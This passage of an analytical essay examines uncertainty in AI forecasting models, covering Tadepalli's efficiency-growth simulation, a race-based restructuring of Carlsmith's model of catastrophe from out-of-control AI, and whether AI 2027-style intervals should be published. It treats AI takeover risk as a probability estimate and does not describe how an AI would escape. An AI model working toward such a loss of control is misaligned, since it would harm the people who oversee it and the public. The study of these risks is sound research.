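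Learning the value of efficiency growth alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between inputs, because whether a given value of g is large enough depends on r.

The range for g is the most important choice in the analysis. Tadepalli combined four published estimates, 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, giving half the weight to the first because it measures the cost of running AI models. He set the spread to the weighted average of the four estimates' uncertainties, so disagreement between the estimates did not widen the range. The lowest estimate lies far below the range.

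Tadepalli could instead have picked one of the four at random in each draw, with the same weights. The 95% range for g would then run from about 0.07 to 2.5, but the chance of meeting the efficiency condition would rise only from 56% to about 57%. The weights matter more, since that chance would have been about 74% if Tadepalli had used only the estimate of 1.17.

The simulation varies numbers within one structure. Tadepalli lists several things that the structure leaves out:

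- It includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power used for experiments, which could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.
- Humans always keep some share of the research tasks, so the model can't describe what happens after full automation.
- AI that becomes better than any human at a task, such as choosing research directions, counts only as more efficient at it.

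Experiments enter only indirectly, through the upper end of the range for r. That value, 1.15, comes from counting experimental computing power as a research input. If that were the baseline, the efficiency returns would be 0.80 and there would be no explosion. A disagreement about the model's structure is thus treated as one end of an input range, and few draws reflect it. In his November post, Tadepalli named experimental computing power as a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration.

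### A risk estimate that changed with the structure

An earlier analysis changed a model's structure but kept its inputs the same. It started from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model, which estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI. In that model, a catastrophe requires every step in a chain to go wrong, so the risk is the product of the steps' probabilities.

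A modeller with experience in health economics noticed that the chain does not account for when events happen. People might learn how to make AI reliably safe before an AI catastrophe, or another disaster might come first. The modeller therefore changed the chain into a model of which event happens first: an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe or a solution to the safety problem. Each simulation drew the time to each event from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, and the earliest event determined the outcome.

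The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The modeller fixed the probability of each step at its survey average, so the fall came from the new structure and the dates it could use. The typical respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, so in a model using only those dates the solution would always arrive too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and modelling a race between the two gives their answers some weight.

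Perturbing the original inputs would not have revealed this. If there are six steps and each probability has an independent error of 10%, the 90% interval around 9.8% is about 6.6% to 14.7%. That range barely includes 6.7%, and an increase of the same proportion would be just as likely. The race, however, moves the estimate in one direction for a stated reason.

The new structure also has weaknesses, as its author acknowledged. It treats a solution as a single event that removes the risk completely, and some of the lost probability moved to other disasters. Other changes could raise the estimate. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that catastrophe may be the default unless many things go right. If six steps each have a 70% chance of happening, the risk is 12% when all six are needed to cause a catastrophe, but 88% when all six are needed to prevent one.

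### Whether to publish such intervals

Kokotajlo and colleagues made their scenario concrete because they found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague", and they offered prizes for the best alternatives. In AXRP's August 2026 interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland accepted that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but he thought detailed hypotheses were worth working out even when each one is unlikely.

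The record gives this view some support. titotal could find the fixed α and run the model backwards only because the code was public. Readers can trace the gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts to two numbers. Detailed predictions can also be partly scored before the milestone arrives. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Later data raised this estimate to about 75%.

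titotal has no objection to rough models as an exercise. The complaint is that a casual reader sees the data and graphs and assumes that the forecast is rigorous, and that people have based life decisions on it. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, on the grounds that precise dates encourage overconfidence, and advised people to make plans that would work under very different outcomes. The shared graph supports the complaint, because people took its fit to new data as evidence for a simulation that had not produced it.

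Tadepalli's paper is careful, but its policy advice includes a number that is too precise. He suggests that a government could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency progress, and calculates that the baseline would need a cut in efficiency returns of about 6%, enough to bring 1.07 down to 1. At 2.52, the top of his 95% interval, the cut would have to be 60%, and in 44% of his draws no cut would be needed. Tadepalli says that the size of the cut depends on how fast efficiency is really growing, but an official could easily remember only the 6%.

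The arguments for publishing apply mainly to the code, the inputs and the reasons for each curve. Most of the danger comes from the headline range, and a forecaster can reduce that danger by reporting a separate range for each growth curve. In the table for the AI 2027 model, that would mean giving 73 months for exponential growth and 37 for superexponential growth, so that readers who reject one curve can still use the range for the other.
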